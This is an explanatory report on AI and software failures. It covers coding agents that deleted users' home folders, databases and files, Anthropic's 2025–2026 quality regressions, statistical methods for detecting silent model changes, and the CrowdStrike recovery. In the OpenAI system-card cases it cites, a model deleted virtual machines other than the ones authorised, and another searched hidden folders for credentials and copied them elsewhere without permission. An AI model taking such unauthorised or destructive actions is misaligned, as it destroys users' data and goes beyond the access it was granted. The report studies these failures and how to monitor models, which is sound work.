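| Matt Shumer | Lost most of the files in his Mac's home folder | Close |
| Joey Kudish | Lost files from his home folder in a clean-up he had not requested; recovered them from backups | Partial |
| Bruno Lemos | Tests run by the agent emptied the tables of a live database | Poor |

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, gave the explanation in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on 16 July. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions. In the most common case, the user had given the agent full access, without the sandbox that limits what it can reach or auto review, which rejects high-risk actions. The agent then tried to point $HOME, the setting that holds the location of the user's home folder, to a temporary folder, and deleted the real home folder by mistake.

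Shumer's account fits this sequence. He acknowledged using full-access mode, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records that a secondary agent misread $HOME and ran a command to delete his home folder. Kudish described a similar error, a wrong or incomplete path. Lemos's case involved a database and a different kind of mistake. OpenAI's explanation therefore confirms that the model deleted users' files but does not account for the lost database.

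OpenAI said such deletions happened "extremely rarely", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, but the company did not say how often people used full access. If few did, deletions could be rare overall but much more common among those who had turned the protections off.

OpenAI had described similar behaviour before the complaints, in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published at launch. In a case from the company's internal use, a user authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model could not find those names, so it chose three other machines without asking, stopped their active processes and forcibly removed working folders. After the user objected, the model stopped and acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might have been lost.

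The system card also suggests that the update made this behaviour more common. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol replay parts of earlier internal coding sessions, with another model simulating tool responses. Sol more often took actions that OpenAI rated severity 3 out of 4, which a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI saw a similar increase in real internal use, but said the absolute rates remained low. It also found that instructions to be especially persistent could make the problem worse, so a customer's own prompts can affect the risk.

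A separate test measured whether a model could finish a task without overwriting a user's work. Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites and matched it on the combined measure. OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautionary instructions, both in this test and in normal use, but trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwrites without them. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* reports that after the deletions, OpenAI promised to change the agent's instructions again, guide more users towards safer permission modes and add safeguards to the software around the model.

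OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 6 August but did not immediately replace the July version of Sol in Codex. Rolling back to GPT-5.5 would probably have reduced the risk but not removed it, because agents running other models have also deleted data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes one case. Sebastien Guillemot was using Anthropic's Claude to write a clean-up script when Anthropic's safety system judged the task risky and switched to less capable versions of the model. One of them, Opus 4.8, correctly identified the home folder as dangerous to delete, then deleted it while cleaning up after a test. Tom's Hardware suspects that the switch contributed, but the original model might have made the same mistake.

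User reports alone therefore cannot show how much GPT-5.6 raised the risk. The system card is better evidence that the model's behaviour got worse, because it compares two versions on the same sessions, though part of the comparison used simulated tools.

### Measuring and limiting an agent's reach

The agents in these cases did not need kernel access to do this damage. With full access, an agent can typically delete whatever its user can. Running in user mode protects the operating system but not the user's data, so a computer may keep running normally after an agent has emptied the home folder. A crash usually leaves the user's files intact.

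An agent's blast radius is therefore the data and systems it can change, including those it can reach with passwords or access tokens it finds. In another case from OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.6 Sol was running a job that could not read its cloud files. The model searched hidden folders for stored credentials and copied them to another machine without the user's authorisation. A customer that counts only the permissions it deliberately gave an agent could underestimate what the agent can reach.

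An agent can do a lot of damage before someone watching it can stop it. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that a Claude agent deleted about 55,550 files in just over 100 seconds, including 48,218 live files it should have left alone. The report is based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the details are uncertain. At that rate, someone who stopped the agent after ten seconds would still have lost about 5,000 files. The agent also destroyed the stored copies in the project's version history, which is a reason to keep backups where it cannot reach them.

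Sandboxes limit in advance how much damage a program can do. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex runs in an isolated container, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex*, so a mistaken deletion there should leave the user's computer untouched. Windows is also due to ask users for consent when programs request access to files. Such a prompt might have made Shumer reconsider, but he had already chosen full access.

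Suppose the insurer introduces an agent that merges duplicate claim records in a database of two million. A fault could damage all two million records if the agent can edit the whole database, but at most 300 if it can edit only the 300 claims assigned to it that day. If a person also has to approve each batch of 20 changes, a fault in the first batch will damage none if the person notices it. That would mean 15 approvals a day, few enough for someone to check each batch properly. With 1,500 a day, the person would probably start approving them without looking.

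## How long a fault takes to notice

One test machine is enough to reveal a crash like CrowdStrike's, because a healthy computer almost never stops with a blue screen minutes after an update. If a fault crashed only one computer in a hundred, a vendor that tried the update on 300 machines would still have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

A behaviour regression is harder to recognise because the old version made mistakes too. If the example insurer's model has always got one in ten claim summaries wrong, a wrong summary on Tuesday doesn't show that the provider changed anything on Monday. The insurer has to compare the error rates before and after the change.

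Worse answers do not always look worse either. In one experiment in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, got 61% of tasks right in the first five turns of a long conversation and 8% in the last twenty. Meanwhile, an automatic score for the stability of its answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and a coherence score fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. The growing conversation history caused the decline, not an update, but an insurer that monitored only how smoothly its summaries read could miss a faulty update in the same way.

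### Why people noticed GPT-4o quickly

The sycophancy in GPT-4o was harder to notice than a crash but much easier to notice than most regressions. OpenAI recognised the problem about two days after the full release, when it was looking at user feedback as well as its own measurements. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model even supported delusions and destructive ideas.

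Several things probably helped users notice the fault. Many had talked to the previous version for months and could compare the two from memory. Some answers, such as praise for a destructive plan, were plainly bad even without a comparison. Every ChatGPT user also received the same change within about a day, so the complaints were consistent. Anthropic's customers had few of these advantages in the two episodes the company later described.

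### Three overlapping faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults in the systems that run its Claude models. The models' weights had not changed, so pinning a model version would not have protected customers.

The longest fault was a routing error. On 5 August Anthropic's system began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming feature that would let the model read a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers misrouted many more short requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first request went to the wrong server would probably have follow-up questions answered there too. About 30% of the people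 who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

Customers' exposure depended on where they bought the model. The error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, which reached its own platform and Google's by 16 September and Amazon's by 18 September.

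Another fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might include a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* reproduces a notice telling users that Opus 4.1 had been worse for 56.5 hours, until 02:00 UTC on 28 August. The dates match, so this was presumably the same fault. If so, Anthropic reversed it in Opus 4.1, but it continued in Sonnet 4 for another five days.

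The remaining fault came from a repair. To write each token, the model calculates a probability for every candidate and picks at random among the likelier ones. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and it added a workaround. The error occurred because parts of the calculation used numbers of different precision and could rank different tokens first. In late August 2025 Anthropic rewrote the code to fix this and removed the workaround. Its engineers did not know that the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and even turning on debugging tools changed the outcome.

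Anthropic reversed this change for its small model, Haiku 3.5, on 4 September, and for Opus 3 on 12 September after noticing user reports that matched the bug. It could not reproduce the problem on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. It also switched to an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) traces another month of complaints to changes in the software around the model. The API that business software uses was unaffected, so the insurer's summaries would have been fine, but any of its programmers who used Claude Code would have been affected.

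On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort", which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the program looked frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and the company explained the change to users within the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added reminders that they could change the setting, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April Anthropic reversed the decision. Unlike the other faults, this was a deliberate tradeoff that Anthropic later judged wrong.

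The change of 26 March was meant to save money when someone returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour. The software should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. The model therefore had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes that the bug also made people use up their allowances faster, which led to a separate set of complaints. Sessions that had never sat idle for an hour behaved normally.

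On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7 along with an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and measured the effect with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic did not say how many tasks that evaluation contained.

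| Fault | Began | Ended | Days live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 18 September on the last platform | 44 |
| Stray characters and syntax errors | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Faulty choice of the next token | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 12 September for Opus 3 | 17 or 18 |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning lost | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
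| Instruction to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

### Why nobody settled the question sooner

Anthropic had evaluations, staff who used the product and a steady stream of complaints, but each had a weakness that the others did not make up for.

In 2025 the evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A stray character in a program may waste the user's time but leave the final answer correct, and the response would still pass on a benchmark that checks only the final answer. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It had not been running them continuously on the live systems, where the routing error was. In 2026 the evaluations Anthropic ran before adding the brevity instruction did not include the one that later showed the drop.

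Staff use failed to reveal the problem for a more accidental reason. Many employees were using a test build of Claude Code instead of the public one. Anthropic found that an unrelated internal experiment had made the lost-reasoning bug hard to reproduce. It also found that a change in how the program displayed the model's thinking had suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tried the public build. The bug also got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause once they were looking for it.

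Users reported worse answers in early August 2025 and again in early March 2026, and both times Anthropic had trouble telling the reports from normal variation in feedback. Overlapping faults made this harder, because users had different symptoms at different times and some saw nothing wrong. In 2025 the company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's server change, which had seemed routine.

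Willison notes that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, which may help explain why Anthropic did not believe its users sooner. A company that rolled back its software every time such complaints increased would often reverse a harmless change. Anthropic's engineers lacked a measurement good enough to distinguish real faults from unfounded complaints, and such a measurement is hard to get.

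### How many graded outputs a comparison takes

Suppose the insurer's model normally gets 90% of summaries right and an update reduces this to 87%. The usual formula for the number of graded outputs needed from each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct outputs before and after the change. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons in which nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real fall from p₁ to p₂. For a fall from 0.90 to 0.87, the formula gives about 1,770 graded outputs per version.

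If the fault affects only a tenth of the traffic, the average falls by 0.3 points instead of 3. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a fall one-tenth as large takes roughly a hundred times as many outputs. The calculation gives about 159,000 per version, which is less than a hundredfold increase because the errors also vary slightly less.

Anthropic's routing error would have been even harder to detect. If, for illustration, it lowered the accuracy of misrouted answers from 90% to 87%, detecting it from average accuracy would have taken about 25 million graded answers per version when it affected 0.8% of requests, and about 63,000 at the 16% peak. The true loss per answer may have been much larger, which would reduce both numbers, but the gap between them helps explain why the problem became noticeable only after 29 August.

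The insurer can grade 150 summaries a day. If checking one against the claim file takes ten minutes, this is 25 hours of work, or a day's work for three or four people. If the insurer already has 1,770 graded summaries from the old version as a baseline, it would need about 12 days to detect the fall to 87%. By then the model would have written 240,000 summaries, about 7,200 more of them wrong than under the old version. With a much larger baseline, the insurer would need only about 840 new grades, which would take just under six days. Detecting the fault that affects a tenth of the traffic would take nearly three years at 150 grades a day.

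If the insurer knows that the faulty tenth consists of claims involving two vehicles, it can grade only those and again notice the fault in 12 days. It would need 1,770 such claims in the baseline and a reason to suspect them. Without such a reason, it might split its 150 daily grades evenly over ten types of claim. Each type would then get 15 grades a day, and noticing the fault would take nearly four months. Running ten separate tests would also raise the chance of at least one false alarm from 5% to about 40%.

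After three days the insurer has 450 new grades and might report "no significant difference", even though so few grades would still be compatible with a fall of about 2.6 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing in advance the smallest loss that matters, 0.3 points on its rating scale. It declares two versions equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin. The insurer could adopt the same rule to avoid mistaking a lack of data for evidence that nothing has changed.

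### Rerunning fixed test questions

The easiest way to reduce the number of grades needed is to give the old and new versions the same claims. Comparing answers claim by claim removes the variation caused by some claims being easier than others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the sample-size formula for this paired design, and *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of 322 test items, gives a convenient approximation. With 80% power and a stricter 1% limit on false alarms, the smallest difference a test can detect is about 3.42 × √(d/n), where n is the number of questions and d is the share of them on which the two versions disagree. For 322 questions, that is 3.3 points if the versions disagree on 3% of them and 9.5 points if they disagree on 25%.

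At the 5% level the multiplier drops to about 2.8. If the insurer's old and new versions disagree on 6% of claims, the insurer would need a fixed set of about 520 claims to detect a three-point fall, compared with 1,770 new grades and a baseline of the same size. The insurer can run all 520 in an hour, and because it already knows the right answers, software can do much of the marking.

An unchanged model can also give different results when asked the same question twice. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites earlier research in which this happened on 2.8% of repeated questions for GPT-3.5 and 7.0% for GPT-4. He recommends a null test, which compares two runs of an unchanged model to see how much apparent change is only noise. In his experiments on two small open models, most of the noise came from the model being tested and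 little from the AI model that graded it, so adding questions improved precision more than finding a better grader would. Repeating each question also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates that averaging 36 answers to each question can, in a controlled comparison, reveal differences about a quarter as large as a single answer to each would.

Kaplan wrote six versions of each question but counted them as one, because answers to paraphrases tend to be right or wrong together. For the same reason, if the insurer rewrites 30 old claims six ways, it has 30 independent tests, not 180.

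One overall score can also hide a change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found clear shifts in two of seven aspects of behaviour, while the combined score did not change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a similar result for a hosted model whose name stayed the same. Between June and August, one diagnostic measure halved and a closely related one did not change. The insurer should therefore score dates, amounts, policy numbers and omissions separately.

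Repeating the same questions gives a precise date for a large change. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) reran the same prediction task on OpenAI's GPT models over 18 months and found that the size of the errors shifted abruptly within a day. The paper attributes the shift to a change at the provider on 20 November 2024.

Like CrowdStrike's tests, a fixed set of questions detects only the faults it can trigger. Even a good set can miss a fault that affects only some requests. At the start of Anthropic's routing error, about four of the insurer's 520 test claims would have gone to the wrong servers. Detection also depends on the model's settings. Kaplan trained a reasoning model on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful, and its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice until he switched its reasoning off. A test that uses more reasoning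 than the live service might therefore pass a model that has become worse in daily work.

### Checking whether anything has changed

Some newer methods skip the question of quality and ask only whether the provider is still running the same model in the same way.

Some LLM services return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to detect changes to a model. Its method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token back, and compares the average probabilities in two batches of requests. The researchers made small changes to five open models and compared detection methods by AUC, the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher alarm score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The single-token method scored 0.915, and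 running it hourly would cost $0.14 a year at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Rerunning 100 algebra questions every hour scored 0.878 and would cost $332 a year.

Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It looks for short inputs for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come next, so that the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other even at its least random setting. A tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and it then returns the same token every time. With five such inputs and three answers to each per check, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing method that also used only the model's text scored 0.61 at the same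 cost. Suitable inputs were found for 73% to 78% of 131 commercial services, depending on how thorough the search was.

Both groups then monitored live services. The 2025 study checked 189 of them hourly for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. It raised an alarm only when the measurement rose 12 standard deviations above its recent average and passed a fixed minimum. The 2026 study checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one.

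Nobody knows how many of the other alarms were false. Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not answer. The laboratory scores are therefore the only firm evidence of accuracy, and they come from small models.

These checks would probably have missed Anthropic's routing error in its first weeks, because each day's fifteen requests would have had only about a one in nine chance of including one that went to the wrong servers. The checks also cannot tell harmful changes from harmless ones or improvements. An insurer that treated every alert as an incident would soon stop reading them, but an alert is a good reason to rerun the fixed claims that day.

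A simpler version works on text the insurer already has. *You've Changed* (2025) compares features such as word count and the share of long words in two batches of a model's output, using a standard statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. With 20,000 summaries a day, the insurer would see a 12% drop in length almost immediately. It could also automatically check the dates and amounts in every summary against the claim file. Even the fall of 0.3 points, which takes 159,000 outputs to detect, would then be noticed in about eight days instead of three years, if the error was one that software can check.

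### Grading samples of live work

Live work includes cases that nobody thought to put in a test set, which is the main reason to grade some of it every day. But a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run once a day on an unchanged model, produces about 18 false alarms a year, and more frequent tests produce more.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measures how often the rolling z-test, which Li calls the industry's standard practice, raises false alarms. The test compares the latest batch of scores with a baseline every time a new score arrives. On two datasets in which nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one and 67% on the other.

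Li's alternative works like a gambler betting against the claim that nothing has changed. The gambler starts with a stake of 1 and sets each bet before seeing the next score. If nothing has changed, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten. If the alarm is set at 10, that limit on false alarms holds however often anyone checks. Li uses a higher threshold because he watches several scores at once. The method gave false alarms in 2 of 60 unchanged runs on each dataset.

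The monitor also missed real declines. Li had a cheap AI model score every output and a stronger one score 30% of them, in runs of 1,200 outputs. When he made the answers worse in only one topic, the monitor detected the decline in 41 of 60 runs on one dataset and 56 of 60 on the other. In a test with a milder decline, a monitor that pooled all the topics never detected it, but one that tracked each topic separately did. This supports splitting the insurer's claims by type, even though that takes longer.

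If an insurer uses an AI model as the grader, both the grader and the model it grades are hosted models that can change without notice. Li tested this by replacing his stronger grader with another version from the same family, which marked slightly more generously. As a safeguard, the grader periodically rescores 200 outputs that people have already marked. Since those outputs never change, a shift in their scores must come from the grader. The check detected the replacement in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other, typically after about 500 outputs.

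*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with an AI model's judgements. In one trial, the error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for the method it was meant to improve on, and kept false alarms below the 15% target. The delay was still about 220 steps because a reliable alarm requires enough evidence to accumulate.

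### Complaints and notices

User complaints can come from any summary and need no graders. Suppose the insurer's handlers report one wrong summary in 50. They would make about 40 reports a day at 90% accuracy and about 52 at 87%. One day at 52 could be chance, but a week at that level very probably isn't if handlers report at a constant rate, so complaints could reveal the fall sooner than grading 150 summaries a day. However, reporting rates rise when people hear that a model has got worse and fall when they are busy. A fault that affects only a tenth of the claims would add about one report a day, too few to notice. The insurer also needs a button that records each complaint against the summary, because spoken complaints would not be counted.

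The provider's notice of a fault is the most authoritative source but often the last to arrive. On 9 September 2025 Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page on its status site, told customers about a routing error that had begun 35 days earlier, on 5 August. It described the issue as resolved, although the fix took another week to reach all of Anthropic's own platform. Three days after the notice, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of affected models, so a customer that had closed its investigation on the 9th would have had to reopen it.

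The table compares the methods. The figures come from different experiments, so they show rough strengths and not a ranking.

| Method | Measured sensitivity or delay | False alarms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions, rerun | 3.3 to 9.5 points with 322 questions (*PolyRoute*) | 1% per comparison, by design | Finds only what the questions can trigger |
| Check for any change | AUC of about 0.9 on small models | Unknown on live services | Does not show whether the change is harmful |
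| Graded samples | 41 and 56 of 60 declines found (Li) | 2 in 60 runs; a rolling z-test gave 67% to 75% | Slow, and the grader can change |
| User complaints | About two days for GPT-4o, several weeks for Anthropic's routing error | Often unfounded, but nobody has measured the rate | Hard to separate from normal grumbling |
| Provider's notice | 35 days for the routing error | Probably few | Depends on the provider noticing and disclosing |

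The methods work faster together. Suppose the provider changes the insurer's model on a Monday night and accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. A daily change check, costing a few dollars a year, could raise an alert on Tuesday morning. Staff would then rerun the 520 fixed claims, with about an 80% chance of confirming the decline that day instead of 12 days later, provided those claims include the kind the model now gets wrong. If the same fault affected only a tenth of requests, it would affect about 52 of the fixed claims and produce one or two extra errors, so the insurer would probably still depend on a handler's complaint or a notice from the provider.

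## Repairing crashed machines

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file 78 minutes after releasing it and put a corrected version on its servers for each sensor to fetch over the internet. Many computers that had already crashed could not fetch the corrected version, because the faulty copy on their disks crashed them again at every start before the network connection was ready.

Some computers downloaded the corrected file before they crashed again. CrowdStrike told customers to try restarting first, preferably on a wired connection, which is ready much sooner than Wi-Fi. Downloading the file was enough, because the sensor uses the newer version even if the old one is still in the folder. Microsoft's support page on the crash, *KB5042421*, mentions customers who succeeded after several restarts. Restarting needs no technical skill, so it was a sensible first instruction to staff, but many computers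 crashed every time.

### The manual repair

CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave customers a procedure for repairing the crashed computers. Each step was simple, but someone had to carry out the procedure on every machine.

| Step | What it involves | What could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Start in recovery mode | Starting in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, or in the Windows Recovery Environment, a small separate system for repairs | Someone has to be at the machine, and the keys to press differ between manufacturers |
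| Unlock the disk | Typing the recovery key for BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows | Every computer has its own key, which the technician has to look up |
| Delete the file | Finding CrowdStrike's folder among the Windows drivers and deleting the file whose name begins C-00000291 | In safe mode, the person needs an administrator's account |
| Restart | Starting Windows normally | The technician may have to restore startup settings changed for the repair |

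Microsoft soon released a tool, described in *KB5042429*, that automated part of this work. An administrator prepares a USB stick on a working Windows computer, then starts the crashed machine from it. The stick can start a small repair system that deletes the file automatically. This doesn't require an administrator account but may require the BitLocker key. Alternatively, the stick can start the computer in safe mode, where someone signs in as an administrator and runs the repair. According to Microsoft's instructions, this option is less likely to require the key.

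Some machines could not start from a USB stick because they had no free port or a security policy forbade it. Microsoft's tool could also start machines over the network, but they needed a wired connection and normally had to be on the same part of the network as the repair server. If neither method worked, technicians could try the manual steps or reinstall Windows. Technicians needed working computers to prepare the sticks, so an IT department whose own machines had crashed had to repair some of them first.

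Virtual servers in a cloud data centre have no physical keyboard, so CrowdStrike told customers to detach the server's virtual disk, attach it to a healthy server, delete the file there and move the disk back. Customers could instead restore a server from a copy saved before 04:09 UTC on 19 July, but they would lose anything written to the disk after that copy was made.

### Disk-encryption keys on servers that had also crashed

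BitLocker prevents a thief from reading the disk of a stolen laptop. A chip in the computer normally unlocks the disk automatically, but after an unusual start the user may have to enter a 48-digit recovery key. Companies usually store these keys centrally. CrowdStrike published separate instructions for retrieving them from seven kinds of management system, including Microsoft's Active Directory, the directory of accounts and computers that many companies run on their own Windows servers.

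If those servers also ran the Falcon sensor, they could crash too. The company then had to repair them before it could unlock the laptops, and if the servers' own disks were encrypted, the keys might exist only on the crashed servers. Some administrators reported this problem at the time. Safe mode was a partial workaround, but it could require a computer's administrator password, and companies often store those passwords centrally too. CrowdStrike published guidance on recovering computers without their keys.

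An organisation can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of its keys somewhere that does not depend on the computers they unlock. But a list of every key would be valuable to a thief, so the copy needs strong protection, and several people need to know how to reach it when email is down.

Staff who worked from home had no technician nearby. CrowdStrike made a video showing remote users how to repair their own laptops if their IT department told them to. Someone then had to give each person the right 48-digit recovery key, often presumably by telephone. Criminals took advantage of the demand for instructions. In the days after the crash, CrowdStrike warned of a fake recovery manual and a fake sensor update, both of which installed software that steals information. Staff therefore needed a way to check that repair instructions came from their employer.

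### What the recovery curve leaves out

CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were online at 5 p.m. Pacific time on 24 July, nearly six days after it released the faulty file, and about 99% at the same time on 29 July, nearly eleven days after the release. Both percentages are relative to the number of sensors connected before the release. The number connected normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so CrowdStrike could not have distinguished 99% from a complete recovery.

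Part of the gain came from automation. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July, the Monday after the crash. By 23 July it had added the faulty file to its list of known threats in its main US and European clouds. If a crashing computer had a strong network connection, the sensor could then remove the file without a technician. Customers on CrowdStrike's US government clouds had to request this. The published figures cannot show how many machines recovered this way, because both date from after the change.

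The percentages are also easy to misread. SC Media's *CrowdStrike CEO says 97% of Windows systems back online* reported that 97% of the "impacted computers" were running again, but CrowdStrike had counted all its Windows sensors, including those on computers that never crashed. If it had 25 million sensors (an invented total) and 8.5 million computers had crashed, the missing 3% would be 750,000 computers, or nearly 9% of those that crashed.

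A connected sensor also shows only that a computer is on and has reached CrowdStrike, not that its applications work. The measure gives a hospital's main database server the same weight as a rarely used laptop. It could understate the recovery, because a customer that removed the sensor to get a computer working would lower the count. Above all, the figures leave out the work that piled up while computers were down.

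### Hospitals

The American Hospital Association said on the day of the crash that the effects varied widely between hospitals (Healthcare Brew, *Hospital services shut down following CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). Some hospitals noticed little or nothing, while others delayed or cancelled procedures or diverted patients. Failures at emergency call centres also affected hospitals. Advisory Board (2024) reported that Harris Health in Texas cancelled elective procedures, while MultiCare kept its emergency department and urgent care centres open even though the crash had affected most of its computer systems.

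B.J. Moore, the chief information officer of Providence, a US hospital group, told Advisory Board that the event's scale made it harder to handle than some cyberattacks. In an attack, alarms go off and staff can contain it by shutting down networks or using firewalls. None of Providence's warning systems would have caught a file from its security supplier.

Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, had a problem about as large as the example insurer would face. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reports that 45,000 of its computers crashed and staff switched to paper. Paul Biddinger, who is responsible for its emergency planning, guessed that half the workforce had never really worked on paper. Clinicians were used to electronic records that prompt them for each detail of a prescription, but the old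 paper forms had only a blank space. The forms now have boxes for the drug, dose, concentration and time. Laboratory staff had to phone results to doctors, which was too slow for thousands of tests a day, so the hospitals have been working on ways to have runners carry written results.

The widest measurement of the damage to hospitals is a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, which checked hospitals' digital services from the internet and found disruption at 759 US hospitals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*, 1,098 services had measurable disruptions. The researchers classed 239 as patient-facing, 169 as relevant to hospital operations and 58 as relevant to research. The other 632 fell into none of these groups, so more than 239 may have been patient-facing.

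CrowdStrike rejected the study, objecting that the researchers had not confirmed that the affected networks ran its software and that Microsoft's Azure cloud had a separate outage at about the same time. This is a fair objection to blaming the faulty file for every disruption. The study may also have missed much of the disruption inside hospitals, because checks from the internet cannot detect a crashed computer at a patient's bedside. The figure of 759 is therefore better evidence of how widespread the trouble was than of how many hospitals CrowdStrike's file affected.

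### Delta and the other airlines

Delta Air Lines had the best-known slow recovery. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated the cost at about $500 million. American and United, also disrupted by the crash, were close to their normal schedules by Monday 22 July. CBS News' *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online* cites an estimate by the insurance services company Parametrix that the crash would cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion. If both estimates are about right, Delta bore roughly a tenth of that total.

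The companies involved disagree about why Delta took so long to recover. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said that staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. Delta's system for tracking crews and matching them to flights also could not keep up with the number of changes. Microsoft's lawyers wrote in August 2024 that Delta had repeatedly declined free help. They suggested that it refused because the crew system ran on other companies' technology, and that Delta had modernised its computers less than its rivals had. CrowdStrike's lawyers said that Delta had not accepted CrowdStrike's offer of on-site help either.

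Delta replied that CrowdStrike's chief executive had offered help too late and that the airline had spent billions of dollars on its own technology. Delta said that about 60% of its most important applications, including backup systems, depended on Windows and CrowdStrike. It sued CrowdStrike in October 2024, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed most of the case to proceed.

These accounts all come from companies with money at stake, but they don't entirely contradict each other. The faulty file may have caused the initial failure, and the crew system may have prolonged it. A crew system that does not run on Windows can still fall behind if the computers that send it information are down. Each cancelled flight also leaves an aircraft and a crew in the wrong city, which makes the next day's schedule harder to run. An airline can therefore need days to recover after all its computers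 are working again.

### What made repairs fast or slow

The evidence on this question is mostly accounts from single organisations, and CrowdStrike attributes the differences in repair times to the complexity of each customer's systems. The repair steps themselves suggest four advantages:

- **Hands on site.** An office with technicians and 500 desktop computers in one building could finish far sooner than a company with the same number of tills in 100 shops.
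- **Access to the keys.** A technician who already had the right key could move straight on to the deletion.
- **Spare systems.** Any computer that was switched off during the 78 minutes was safe to use afterwards. Mass General Brigham has trained staff to use computers in each clinical area that keep local copies of critical information, such as medical records, for when the network fails. Such a machine would help in a crash like CrowdStrike's only if it did not receive the same faulty update.
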